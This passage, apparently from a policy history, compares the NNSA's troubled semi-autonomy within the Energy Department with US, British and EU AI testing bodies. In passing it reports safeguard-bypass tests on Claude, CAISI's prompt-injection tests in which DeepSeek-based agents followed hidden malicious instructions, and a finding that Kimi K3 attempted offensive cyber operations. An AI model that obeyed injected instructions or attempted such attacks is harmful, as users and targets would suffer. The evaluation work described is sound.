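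About 100 federal employees oversaw Y-12, and inspectors had recently cited the site as an example of good security. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015), the record of a March 2014 hearing, auditors described the NNSA's supervision as "eyes-on, hands-off." NNSA staff watched the contractors but either lacked the authority to challenge their security decisions or did not use it.

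Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, was one of three people whom Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked to investigate. He found that DOE had fired the contractor responsible and that some of the contractor's employees had lost their jobs. As far as he could tell, the government's overseers had moved to similar posts or faced no action.

The boundary between DOE and the NNSA had little to do with the false alarms. But Rudman had promised that clear accountability would bring security. Twelve years after the agency opened, a hundred overseers had missed a problem that anyone in the command center could have noticed.

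### Projects over budget

The NNSA's largest projects cost far more than it had expected. The House Armed Services Committee's hearing record gives these figures for four of them:

| Project | Early estimate | Later estimate | Position in early 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refurbishing the B61 bomb | $4 billion (2010) | $8 billion | Three years late |
| Plutonium facility at Los Alamos | $975 million (2005) | $5.8 billion (2010) | Postponed after about $1 billion of spending |
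| Uranium facility at Y-12 | $1.1 billion (2004) | $7.5 billion (2011) | Under redesign after about $1.2 billion of spending |
| Plant in South Carolina to turn plutonium into reactor fuel | $4.8 billion (2007) | $7.7 billion (2012) | Headed for "cold standby" after more than $3 billion of spending |

At Y-12, the designers made the ceiling too low for the equipment, which added another $500 million to the cost. The NNSA canceled the South Carolina plant in 2018.

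Augustine and Mies blamed the NNSA's overruns on weak project management, poor cost estimates and a failure to compare alternatives before committing to a design. The NNSA inherited these problems from DOE, whose contract management GAO had put on its list of high-risk government programs in 1990, ten years before the NNSA opened. DOE offices without the NNSA's autonomy had mixed results. At the cleanup office, the expected cost of a waste treatment plant at Hanford rose from $4.3 billion to more than $12 billion, while the Office of Science improved so much that GAO took it off the list in 2009. Separation therefore seems to have had little effect on the overruns.

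### An agency without agreed boundaries

Two members of the House Armed Services Committee, one from each party, asked GAO to examine the NNSA's security and management. The review ran from March 2005 to January 2007. Auditors compared ten years of security inspections and interviewed officials at headquarters, in the field and elsewhere in DOE.

Their main organizational finding was that DOE and the NNSA had never agreed on what "separately organized" meant. Congress had told DOE to write a plan for the new agency, but Richardson's January 2000 plan hardly addressed the question and gave DOE officials second jobs in the NNSA. Congress banned these dual appointments later that year, but nobody wrote general rules to replace them.

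DOE's lawyers maintained that the NNSA should be treated like any other part of the department. According to NNSA officials, the lawyers used that argument to delay a process for approving the agency's own policies. DOE also blocked the NNSA's purchasing regulations from 2004, so the agency had to ask for exceptions to DOE's regulations. An order dividing responsibility for information technology remained a draft for more than two years, and DOE and the NNSA sent contractors duplicate requests for data. Sandia did not know whether to demagnetize old computer media, as the NNSA's security office required, or physically destroy them, as a DOE manual required.

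The two counterintelligence offices had written rules but still fought. The NNSA's office wanted to focus on preventing espionage and spend more at the weapons sites, where a leak would do the most damage. DOE's office emphasized investigating past incidents. It also controlled the budget for the headquarters staff whom both offices were supposed to direct. In August 2005, the NNSA's counterintelligence chief asked DOE to consider moving resources to the sites most at risk. She had received no answer by November 2006.

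Congress settled the dispute by putting all counterintelligence under DOE until September 2010. Fear of Chinese espionage had been the main reason for creating the NNSA, but the agency lost control of its own counterintelligence within seven years. The members of Congress who negotiated the change made it reluctantly and doubted that DOE had ever fully carried out the original law.

GAO also looked for an agency that the NNSA could copy. The Rudman panel had suggested the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Officials at both told the auditors that their agencies had no special status within their departments. NOAA had its own budget and personnel offices, but everyone understood that the Commerce Department's offices had the final say. This seriously weakened the panel's case, because it had cited both agencies as examples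 of successful semi-autonomy. They may have worked well because nobody disputed who was in charge.

GAO recommended written procedures for how DOE and the NNSA should work together and resolve conflicts. It also recommended better training, more complete security data and an independent office to check the NNSA's cost estimates. It did not recommend a new structure, and in 2013 its officials told Congress that a drastic reorganization to increase the NNSA's independence was still unnecessary and might not solve its management problems.

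GAO's remedy would have required few resources, but it assumed that both sides wanted an agreement. DOE's lawyers had little reason to sign procedures that reduced the department's control. The NNSA's staff managed about 40 percent of the department's budget and programs, but the agency had only 35 lawyers to argue back, including its general counsel, compared with 277 in the rest of DOE.

### The case for more autonomy

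Other reviewers thought the NNSA had too little independence. In January 2006, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that DOE officials were still micromanaging the agency. The task force considered asking the energy secretary to enforce the 1999 law but had little confidence that DOE's culture would change. It rejected moving the agency to the Defense Department and preferred a new National Nuclear Weapons Agency, which would report to the president through a board of cabinet secretaries.

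Most of the former officials whom GAO interviewed disagreed. The NNSA's second administrator said the agency was so entangled with DOE that the drawbacks of full independence would outweigh the benefits. Another former official thought Congress should either make the agency completely independent or fold it back into DOE.

The best-known proposal for more autonomy came from the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States. Congress had asked it to review the country's entire nuclear strategy, including the NNSA. William Perry, a former defense secretary, chaired the commission, and its vice chairman was James Schlesinger, who had tried to make the AEC a more impartial regulator in 1971. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States*, working groups of outside experts assisted the members,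 including one on the nation's nuclear infrastructure. The commission delivered its final report on May 6, 2009.

In *America's Strategic Posture* (2009), the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States wrote that the NNSA had "failed to meet the hopes of its founders" and might have become part of the problem. Congress had created the agency to protect the laboratories from intrusive supervision, but the agency's own staff were now supervising them intrusively. The commission proposed a separate agency that would report to the president through the energy secretary. The rest of DOE would no longer control the agency's budget and rules. The commission also wanted outside regulators, such as the federal workplace safety agency, to take over where they already set standards for similar work.

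This diagnosis only partly supports the remedy. Removing DOE's staff would help if they were obstructing the NNSA, but if the NNSA's own employees had adopted the same habits, they would bring those habits to a new agency. The commission acknowledged this and warned that a new reporting structure would not eliminate the problems.

Naval Reactors, the NNSA office that develops propulsion for submarines and aircraft carriers, was the best evidence for more autonomy. Its head also reports to the Navy and serves an eight-year term, and the office is exempt from DOE's general orders. Every review praised the office. It checks the safety of its own reactors, and the Navy has never reported a reactor accident.

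However, Naval Reactors had a strong culture long before the NNSA existed. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it over three decades, choosing and training his officers himself. Congress could copy the program's legal status more easily than its staff. Representative Mac Thornberry, who had helped found the NNSA, said Congress had studied Naval Reactors in 1999 to learn why it succeeded. By 2014 he was less sure what the example proved, and noted that some sailors at its training school had recently cheated.

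### "The NNSA experiment"

After the Y-12 break-in, Congress appointed a panel, led by Augustine and Mies, to study how the country governed its nuclear weapons work. Its 12 members included Ellen Tauscher and John Spratt, who had disagreed in 2000 over the assessment of Richardson's plan, as well as a former NRC chairman, a former head of Naval Reactors and T. J. Glauthier, who had been DOE's deputy secretary when the NNSA was founded. The panel visited most of the major sites, interviewed dozens of witnesses and compared the NNSA with successful organizations in government and industry. It could also draw on about 50 earlier studies, most of which had reached similar conclusions.

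In their interim findings in the spring of 2014, the panel's leaders said the experiment in semi-autonomy had failed "as implemented." Augustine and Mies, in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, listed five disorders:

- National leaders had lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War.
- The relationship between DOE and the NNSA was flawed.
- Both organizations lacked sound management.
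- Federal officials and the contractors who ran the sites distrusted each other.
- The NNSA worked poorly with the Defense Department, its main customer.

Only one of these five was about the agency's legal position. The panel's leaders called organizational change the easy part of the reform and said the main problems were cultural. They also said the country's nuclear deterrent was sound and the danger lay in the long term.

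### How many offices could say no

The panel explained how semi-autonomy had gone wrong. The NNSA got its own support staff, but DOE's lawyers, accountants and safety officials kept their influence over the NNSA's work, so many decisions had to satisfy two offices.

The NNSA also had to follow most DOE orders. To change one, it needed approval from a review board that included representatives of DOE's three under secretaries, its lawyers and its health and security office. If the board could not agree, the deputy secretary decided. One official at a weapons site told the panel that he received direction on safety and infrastructure from five bodies, including the outside safety board that Congress had created in 1988, and asked how he was supposed to do his job.

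If five offices each approve nine out of ten proposals, and each decides independently, only 59 percent of proposals get past all five. About two-fifths of the work stops, even though no single office looks obstructive. When an approved project fails, each office can say that four others also checked it.

The incentives made this worse. DOE's support staff had to answer for accidents but not for late warheads, so they tried to remove even small risks. Critics of the NRC make the same complaint about its reviewers. Site managers had to answer for the warheads but could not overrule the support staff. At one site, 80 percent of the contractor's performance fee depended on matters other than its main mission. Supervisors responded by checking paperwork, which helps explain how Y-12 had both a hundred overseers and hundreds of false alarms a day.

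In 2005, DOE began to let the NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes nonnuclear weapon parts, follow ordinary industrial standards instead of DOE's orders wherever suitable standards existed. Plant officials estimated that this removed about 55 percent of their DOE-specific requirements. An outside audit in 2008 put the personnel savings at about 12 percent, and the federal office at the plant shrank from 50 people to 40. In 2012, the plant reported 0.4 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 0.9 across the weapons complex and 2.4 in American industry.

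An internal NNSA team wanted to extend this approach to nonnuclear work at Sandia and the Nevada test site, but headquarters staff refused. The figures are encouraging, though the plant itself supplied most of them, and a factory that handles little nuclear material should be safer than Los Alamos anyway. They are some evidence that DOE could reduce the burden on the laboratories without changing the NNSA's legal status.

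Some lawmakers worried about weakening oversight. Representative Loretta Sanchez pointed out that the government had paid more than $10 billion to compensate workers harmed by radiation or toxic materials at DOE's nuclear sites. Those workers or their families might have disagreed that DOE had too many people able to stop dangerous work. Mies replied that he wanted better oversight, not less.

### Reintegration under the secretary

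The panel published its final report in November 2014. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, counted 19 major recommendations. The central one was to replace the NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside DOE. The energy secretary would set policy and be fully responsible for the weapons program, and the office's director would run it. The plan would eliminate overlapping staffs and rename the department the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security. The panel also wanted the Senate Armed Services Committee to approve nominees for secretary and deputy secretary, and contractors to receive fixed fees instead of bonuses for compliance.

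Mies argued that semi-autonomy was unstable because no secretary would willingly leave the weapons program alone. It consumed more than 40 percent of DOE's budget, and the secretary had to certify every year that the weapons were safe and reliable. He told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2016 that the NNSA had enough autonomy to annoy the rest of DOE but too little to direct itself, which made it "neither fish nor fowl." He had commanded a submarine with engineering, weapons and navigation departments, and said he could not have run it if one of them had been semi-autonomous.

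At the same hearing, Augustine explained the panel's choice among four options: keeping the existing arrangement, moving the weapons program to the Defense Department, making it an independent agency like NASA, and returning it fully to DOE. He called independence "a very inferior second best option." An independent agency would have no cabinet seat, would find it harder to attract good leaders, and would need its own support staff. It would also lose touch with DOE's other laboratories, such as Oak Ridge, that worked on nuclear security. He cited the recent negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, in which Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a physicist, had relied on experts from across the laboratories.

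The argument also depended on having a secretary like Moniz. The panel wanted future secretaries to understand nuclear weapons, but when Congress asked how to ensure this, Augustine admitted that the panel had no real recommendation beyond careful confirmation hearings. Moniz's successor in 2017 was Rick Perry, a former governor of Texas who had once proposed abolishing the department. The Rudman panel had wanted to insulate the weapons program because so few energy secretaries knew much about it, and this concern still applied.

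Thornberry agreed that the NNSA had not worked, but reminded the panel why Congress had duplicated the staffs. Before 2000, the weapons program had so much of DOE's money that officials throughout the department wanted a say in it. "I don't want to go backwards to those days either," he said. The panel's proposal would remove the NNSA's support offices without guaranteeing that DOE's would behave differently.

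The words "as implemented" also matter, because Clinton and Richardson resisted the 1999 law from the start and DOE went on blocking the NNSA's separate rules. The NNSA's first 14 years therefore show what happened when a department did not accept semi-autonomy. They are weaker evidence of how the Rudman panel's design would have worked if DOE had cooperated. But Congress could not choose which department would carry out its law, and a design has a serious fault if it depends on the cooperation of officials who lose power under it.

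Augustine wanted the person who produced a weapon to be responsible for producing it safely, with no separate safety staff able to stop the work. This makes sense for someone who runs a factory, and an outside board would still inspect the NNSA's plants. But it closely resembles the arrangement that failed at the AEC, where the officials promoting the breeder reactor also decided how much safety research to pay for. The panel was trying to get a government program finished and had not studied how to judge private companies' products, so its case for reintegration should not be applied to that task.

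### The commission on the national laboratories

The next review covered all 17 of DOE's laboratories. Congress created a commission to conduct it in the 2014 appropriations act, and Moniz chose the nine members from a list drawn up by the president's science advisers. Jared Cohon, a former president of Carnegie Mellon University, led it with Glauthier, who had just served on the Augustine-Mies panel. The commission visited every laboratory, heard 85 witnesses and made 36 recommendations in October 2015.

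The commission mainly found that trust had broken down between DOE and its laboratories, and it blamed both sides. DOE had hired contractors for their expertise and then told them in detail how to work. The laboratories had not always been open about what they were doing. The commission wanted DOE to decide what research it needed and let the laboratories decide how to do it, as long as they accounted for the results. For example, a laboratory should be able to build an ordinary office building or sign an agreement with a company without asking for approval each time.

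The commission also found that laboratories under DOE's Office of Science generally had better relations with the department than the others did. Because the Office of Science had no autonomy, this finding weakens the argument that the NNSA's troubles came from being inside DOE. The office had an easier job, since most of its research is unclassified and less dangerous, but its record shows that people in an ordinary DOE office could supervise a laboratory well.

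More than 50 commissions had studied the laboratories over four decades, and each had repeated much of what the last one said because nobody had acted on it. Cohon and Glauthier therefore proposed a permanent independent body to advise Congress and check whether DOE kept its promises. Moniz preferred to use his existing advisory board, and asked Mies and Richard Meserve, who had chaired the NRC during the Davis-Besse dispute, to lead a group that would follow up on the earlier reports. Cohon said a board chosen by the secretary could advise him but could not give Congress the independent advice it needed.

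### Signs of progress

Congress kept the NNSA and asked two outside bodies, the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), to monitor its reform from 2016 to 2020. Theirs was the only major review of the agency designed to track change over several years. *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (National Academies Press, 2017) explains that their joint panel began with the Augustine-Mies diagnosis.

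In its early reports, the panel criticized the NNSA for having no clear plan for reform and no good way to measure the results. By its final report in 2020, the panel found real progress. NNSA leaders had set out who was responsible for what and were working better with the laboratories. But people at the sites still complained of burdensome rules, and the panel thought the agency needed better evidence that the changes were working and would last.

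The NNSA improved without any change in its legal status, which weakens the claim that semi-autonomy could never work. The improvement also gives some support to Frank Klotz, who led the agency from 2014 to 2018 and rejected the verdict that it had failed. Augustine himself told Congress in 2016 that Moniz and Klotz had made a great deal of progress but still had a long way to go. Glauthier agreed that warhead refurbishments were getting back on schedule but warned that this depended on a few individuals.

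The argument for keeping the existing arrangement is mostly practical. A reorganization takes years, and the NNSA would have to carry it out while refurbishing much of the nuclear arsenal. Managers who know each other can settle many disputes that the 1999 law left open. But their successors may not get along, and DOE's earlier reforms often disappeared when the officials behind them left.

Writers at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, want to go much further and create a separate department for nuclear weapons. That would answer Augustine's strongest objection to independence, since the head of a department would sit in the cabinet. His other objections would remain, because the new department would still need its own lawyers, accountants and inspectors, and Oak Ridge and the other science laboratories would still belong to DOE.

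Congressional committees disagreed about the NNSA partly along lines of responsibility. The House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the weapons program, had pushed for the program's separation from DOE. Several members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees DOE, had opposed the separation and welcomed the proposal to reverse it. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the committee's oversight subcommittee, complained that negotiators had created the NNSA "in the dead of night."

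### What semi-autonomy protected, 2020 to 2025

In early 2020, NNSA administrator Lisa Gordon-Hagerty wanted a budget of about $20 billion for the following year, but Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette and the White House budget office favored a smaller request. Republican members of Congress and President Trump sided with her. That November, three days after the presidential election, Brouillette forced her to resign. Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused him of disrespecting the NNSA's semi-autonomy. The agency's separate budget helped her win the argument over money, because Congress had a specific figure to defend, but it did not protect her job.

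The agency's ordinary employees were also vulnerable to dismissal. On February 13, 2025, as the Trump administration cut jobs across the government, DOE dismissed probationary NNSA staff. News organizations reported that more than 300 of the agency's roughly 2,000 federal employees had lost their jobs, while DOE put the number below 50. Some worked at Pantex, the Texas plant where the NNSA assembles and takes apart warheads. Officials began to reverse the decision within about a day, and the acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals. Managers had trouble reaching some employees because DOE had already shut off their work email.

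The 1999 law does not shield the NNSA's staff from the secretary or the president. Full independence would probably not have helped, because the pressure for cuts came from the White House. Alarm at the agency and in Congress over who would look after the weapons seems to have protected the staff better than their legal status did. A less famous agency could not count on the same reaction.

In July 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software to break into systems around the world, including the NNSA's. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to groups backed by the Chinese government. DOE said the attack had affected very few of its systems, and officials knew of no classified information that had been lost. The department credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. The NNSA's semi-autonomy made little difference, because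 it used the same commercial software as the rest of DOE.

Three months later, Congress failed to pass a budget, and the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees without pay, the first such furlough in its history. Fewer than 400 remained at work. The NNSA's separate budget line did not help, because the agency, like others, still needed Congress to approve its money.

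## AI testing bodies inside departments that promote AI, 2023 to 2026

Congress limited who can give orders to the NNSA's staff, though officials often ignored the limits. No law establishes the American AI testing center. At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created it within NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Since then, commerce secretaries and White House officials have changed its name, mission and leaders by executive decision. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would establish the center in law.

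NIST was a sensible place to start because it had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023 and had no power to punish companies. A company that hands over an unreleased model wants to know that the testers will not punish it. The institute also hired people who knew the technology well, such as Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as people intend.

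In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The companies did not have to sign, and they could release a model whatever the testers found.

The first joint test with Britain's institute, in autumn 2024, involved an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers gave the model biology problems, hacking challenges and programming tasks, and compared its results with those of earlier models. They also tried to get it to answer requests it was supposed to refuse. The American testers used publicly known methods, most of which worked. The two institutes published their report in November, about four weeks after the model's release, giving potential users information about weak safeguards that companies are usually reluctant to publicize.

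### A new name and a second job

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute's standards were already voluntary.

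The center kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Lutnick also wanted it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and to help the United States dominate international AI standards. This gave the testers some of the work of promoting the industry, which other Commerce offices had mostly done until then.

The center's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, served both security and the promotion of American AI. The testers built AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on leading American models. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominated. The finding may well be right, and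 businesses needed to know about it. But a commerce department has a strong incentive to publish the faults of a foreign rival, so the report is poor evidence of how the department would treat an equally bad finding about an American company.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over the military's use of its models. The White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly because of that dispute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still completing the hiring process when he was removed, but Khanna (2026), in a letter to Lutnick, wrote that he had been in the job for four days.

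His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run DOE's Office of Science in Trump's first term. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official disclosed the invitation months later, in the October report that Reuters relayed. The White House was therefore involved in running the center well before anyone announced plans to move its staff.

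On May 5, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Transformer reports that the department removed the section of its website about the agreements later that month without giving a reason.

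### Why the reports stopped

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." He also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models could carry out cyberattacks, a job that overlapped with CAISI's. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. Companies could volunteer to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release; an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

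This was an odd division of labor. CAISI already had agreements with the companies, and its staff knew how to run the tests. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

A week later, on June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some of their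 colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not explain the halt and told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The security argument deserves some weight. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help a criminal decide which model to use, and a list of tricks that defeat its safeguards would help even more. But the center could have published its overall findings and kept the dangerous details in a classified annex, as Congress required of DOE's counterintelligence office.

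Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to the order's secrecy on other grounds, arguing that outsiders cannot contest decisions made inside an intelligence agency. It treats the halt at CAISI as an early sign of the same approach. The article is right that classification makes errors harder to correct, because university researchers who might have noticed that the NSA had underestimated a model will never see the test.

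Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected for almost the opposite reason. In a June 30 letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that its research helped American developers compete and steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Promoters of an industry can therefore also want test results published, at least while those results favor their own companies.

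Officials did not stop everything. On July 8, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of a Chinese model. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. The model's hacking skills were similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. Later in July, the UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Khanna quotes its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

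The center published its findings on Chinese models and withheld those on American ones. One legitimate explanation is that anyone can download an open-weight model, so keeping its abilities secret protects very little, and defenders need a warning. Publishing selectively also suits a department that wants American companies to sell more AI. Both motives fit what the center did, so an outsider cannot tell which mattered more.

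Even the center's assessments of Chinese models became less complete. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in his letter of August 13 that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in those models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the center to study both and publish the results "as appropriate." Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 the missing results, the blocked reports, the missing web pages and the loss of two directors.

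### Testing without influence

The second of those directors, Fall, had resigned on July 20 after about three months. A department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But in April, a department spokesman had announced Fall as the center's "next Director" without saying the appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but there was still none in November.

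By then the center had little say in the decisions its tests were meant to inform. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic technology days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. The decisions depended more on a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Transformer's main funder supports work on AI safety, and the article favors a stronger center, but the article's account fits the June order, which gave the main testing role to other agencies.

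The AEC's regulators had the legal power to stop a reactor but sometimes hesitated to use it. Nobody had to act on CAISI's findings, however strict its testers were, so protecting the testers from pressure would solve only part of the problem.

The center was also short of money. Its annual allocation had not risen since fiscal year 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," since the experts it needs can easily earn more at the companies whose models they test. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought the center would need closer to $100 million a year.

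OpenAI also called for a stronger center that summer. It has an interest in one, because a government test can reassure customers, and a technically competent tester that cannot forbid anything threatens a company less than a regulator does. The support may still be sincere, but OpenAI might feel differently about a center that could delay its products.

### The super intelligence order and the accord

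The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials had called the halt in CAISI's reports a pause while they put the June order into effect. The pause could naturally have ended when the framework was finished, but CAISI did not resume its reports on American models.

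On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed another order. According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), the order made "super intelligence," or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Six leading AI companies signed a separate accord with him that day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

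These commitments are useful because a company will find it harder to ignore a dangerous test result if its directors have to hear about it. But the companies are mainly responsible for checking themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

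Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar in October, and that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up their own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could take over part of the standards work that had been the main reason for putting the testing center in NIST.

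The day after the signing, NIST updated its general AI web page, now titled "Super intelligence." By October 12 the testing center had taken its present name, CAISSI. The full name does not include the words "testing," "safety" or "security," although testing models is still the center's main work.

### Moving toward the White House

Also on October 12, the plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross became public. On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two anonymous former officials, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account describes a formal transfer. An informal arrangement is in some ways worse for accountability, because Congress can look up who has legal authority over an agency but would have trouble finding out whom its staff informally report to.

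The summer's events support the hope that being closer to the president will help the center. White House officials made the decisions without paying much attention to CAISSI's technical knowledge. One of those officials gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving the center's leaders closer. If those leaders sit in the meetings where the president's staff decide whether to block a model, the center's tests may begin to affect those decisions. Kratsios, one of the two officials they would report to, has publicly supported a larger budget, but no increase had followed by November.

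Cairncross's record supports the critics who fear that findings will be softened. He helped stop the center's public reports in June. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* recounts that his office reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for information, and at the end of October declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework. No one has shown that he or anyone else changed a test result. Still, the center's staff would report to an official who has repeatedly chosen secrecy, which would make a changed result very hard to detect.

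The center has continued to publish some work on methods. On October 28, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests for chemical risks from AI models that it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it the first benchmark from that partnership. The arrangement is a sensible way to stretch $10 million, but Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The government is therefore relying for some of its tests on a company with ties to the industry being tested. The AEC's regulators depended on reactor developers for experiments in much the same way.

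On November 24, the center asked for public comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model improves people's ability to do something, such as carry out a laboratory procedure they could not manage alone. Guidance like this helps other testers do better work, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular American model performed.

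### Three offices and four tests

Britain and the European Union also put AI oversight in departments that promote the technology. The table compares the three bodies on the four earlier tests and on their power over companies.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | NIST's director and the commerce secretary; informally, White House officials | Senior officials and ministers in the technology department | Senior officials in the European Commission's digital department, and the commissioners |
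| Budget | NIST; $10 million a year, plus a loan | The technology department; roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | The European Commission |
| Dismissal of the head | The commerce secretary, on White House instructions if necessary | The technology department, under civil service rules | The European Commission, under EU staff rules |
| Holding back a report | Any of the officials above it | The technology department | The European Commission |
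| Power over a model | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw it and fine its provider |

CAISI does badly on every test, but the Commerce Department's interest in promoting AI does not explain most of its problems. The White House removed Burns, and its officials stopped the reports. Moving the center out of NIST would not have prevented either event. A law giving the director a fixed term might have made removing Burns more awkward, and a legal duty to publish would have made stopping the reports much harder.

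### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute began in 2023 as a government task force with £100 million. Its chairman reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The task force became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's program to build data centers, attract AI companies and spread AI through public services.

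In February 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. The department was therefore seeking to work with two companies whose models its own staff tested.

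The institute has nonetheless continued to publish. In July 2026, AISI released test results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, as part of its research on trends in AI. It used narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, to check for particular hacking skills. It also used "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. A model can do well on the narrow tasks but poorly on the cyber ranges. In October, the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers test models during training, according to Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

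The British institute also appears to find more weaknesses than CAISI. Transformer reports that the safety information OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable lists several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that CAISI did. This is imperfect evidence, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings confidentially. But the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer, which counts the American loan, estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

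The institute is also well connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been the chief AI officer at Britain's signals intelligence agency. Having officials hold two jobs weakened the NNSA, but Leung's second job gives the institute a say in decisions outside its department. It could also make her reluctant to publish findings that would embarrass the prime minister, so the arrangement works best while the prime minister wants thorough tests.

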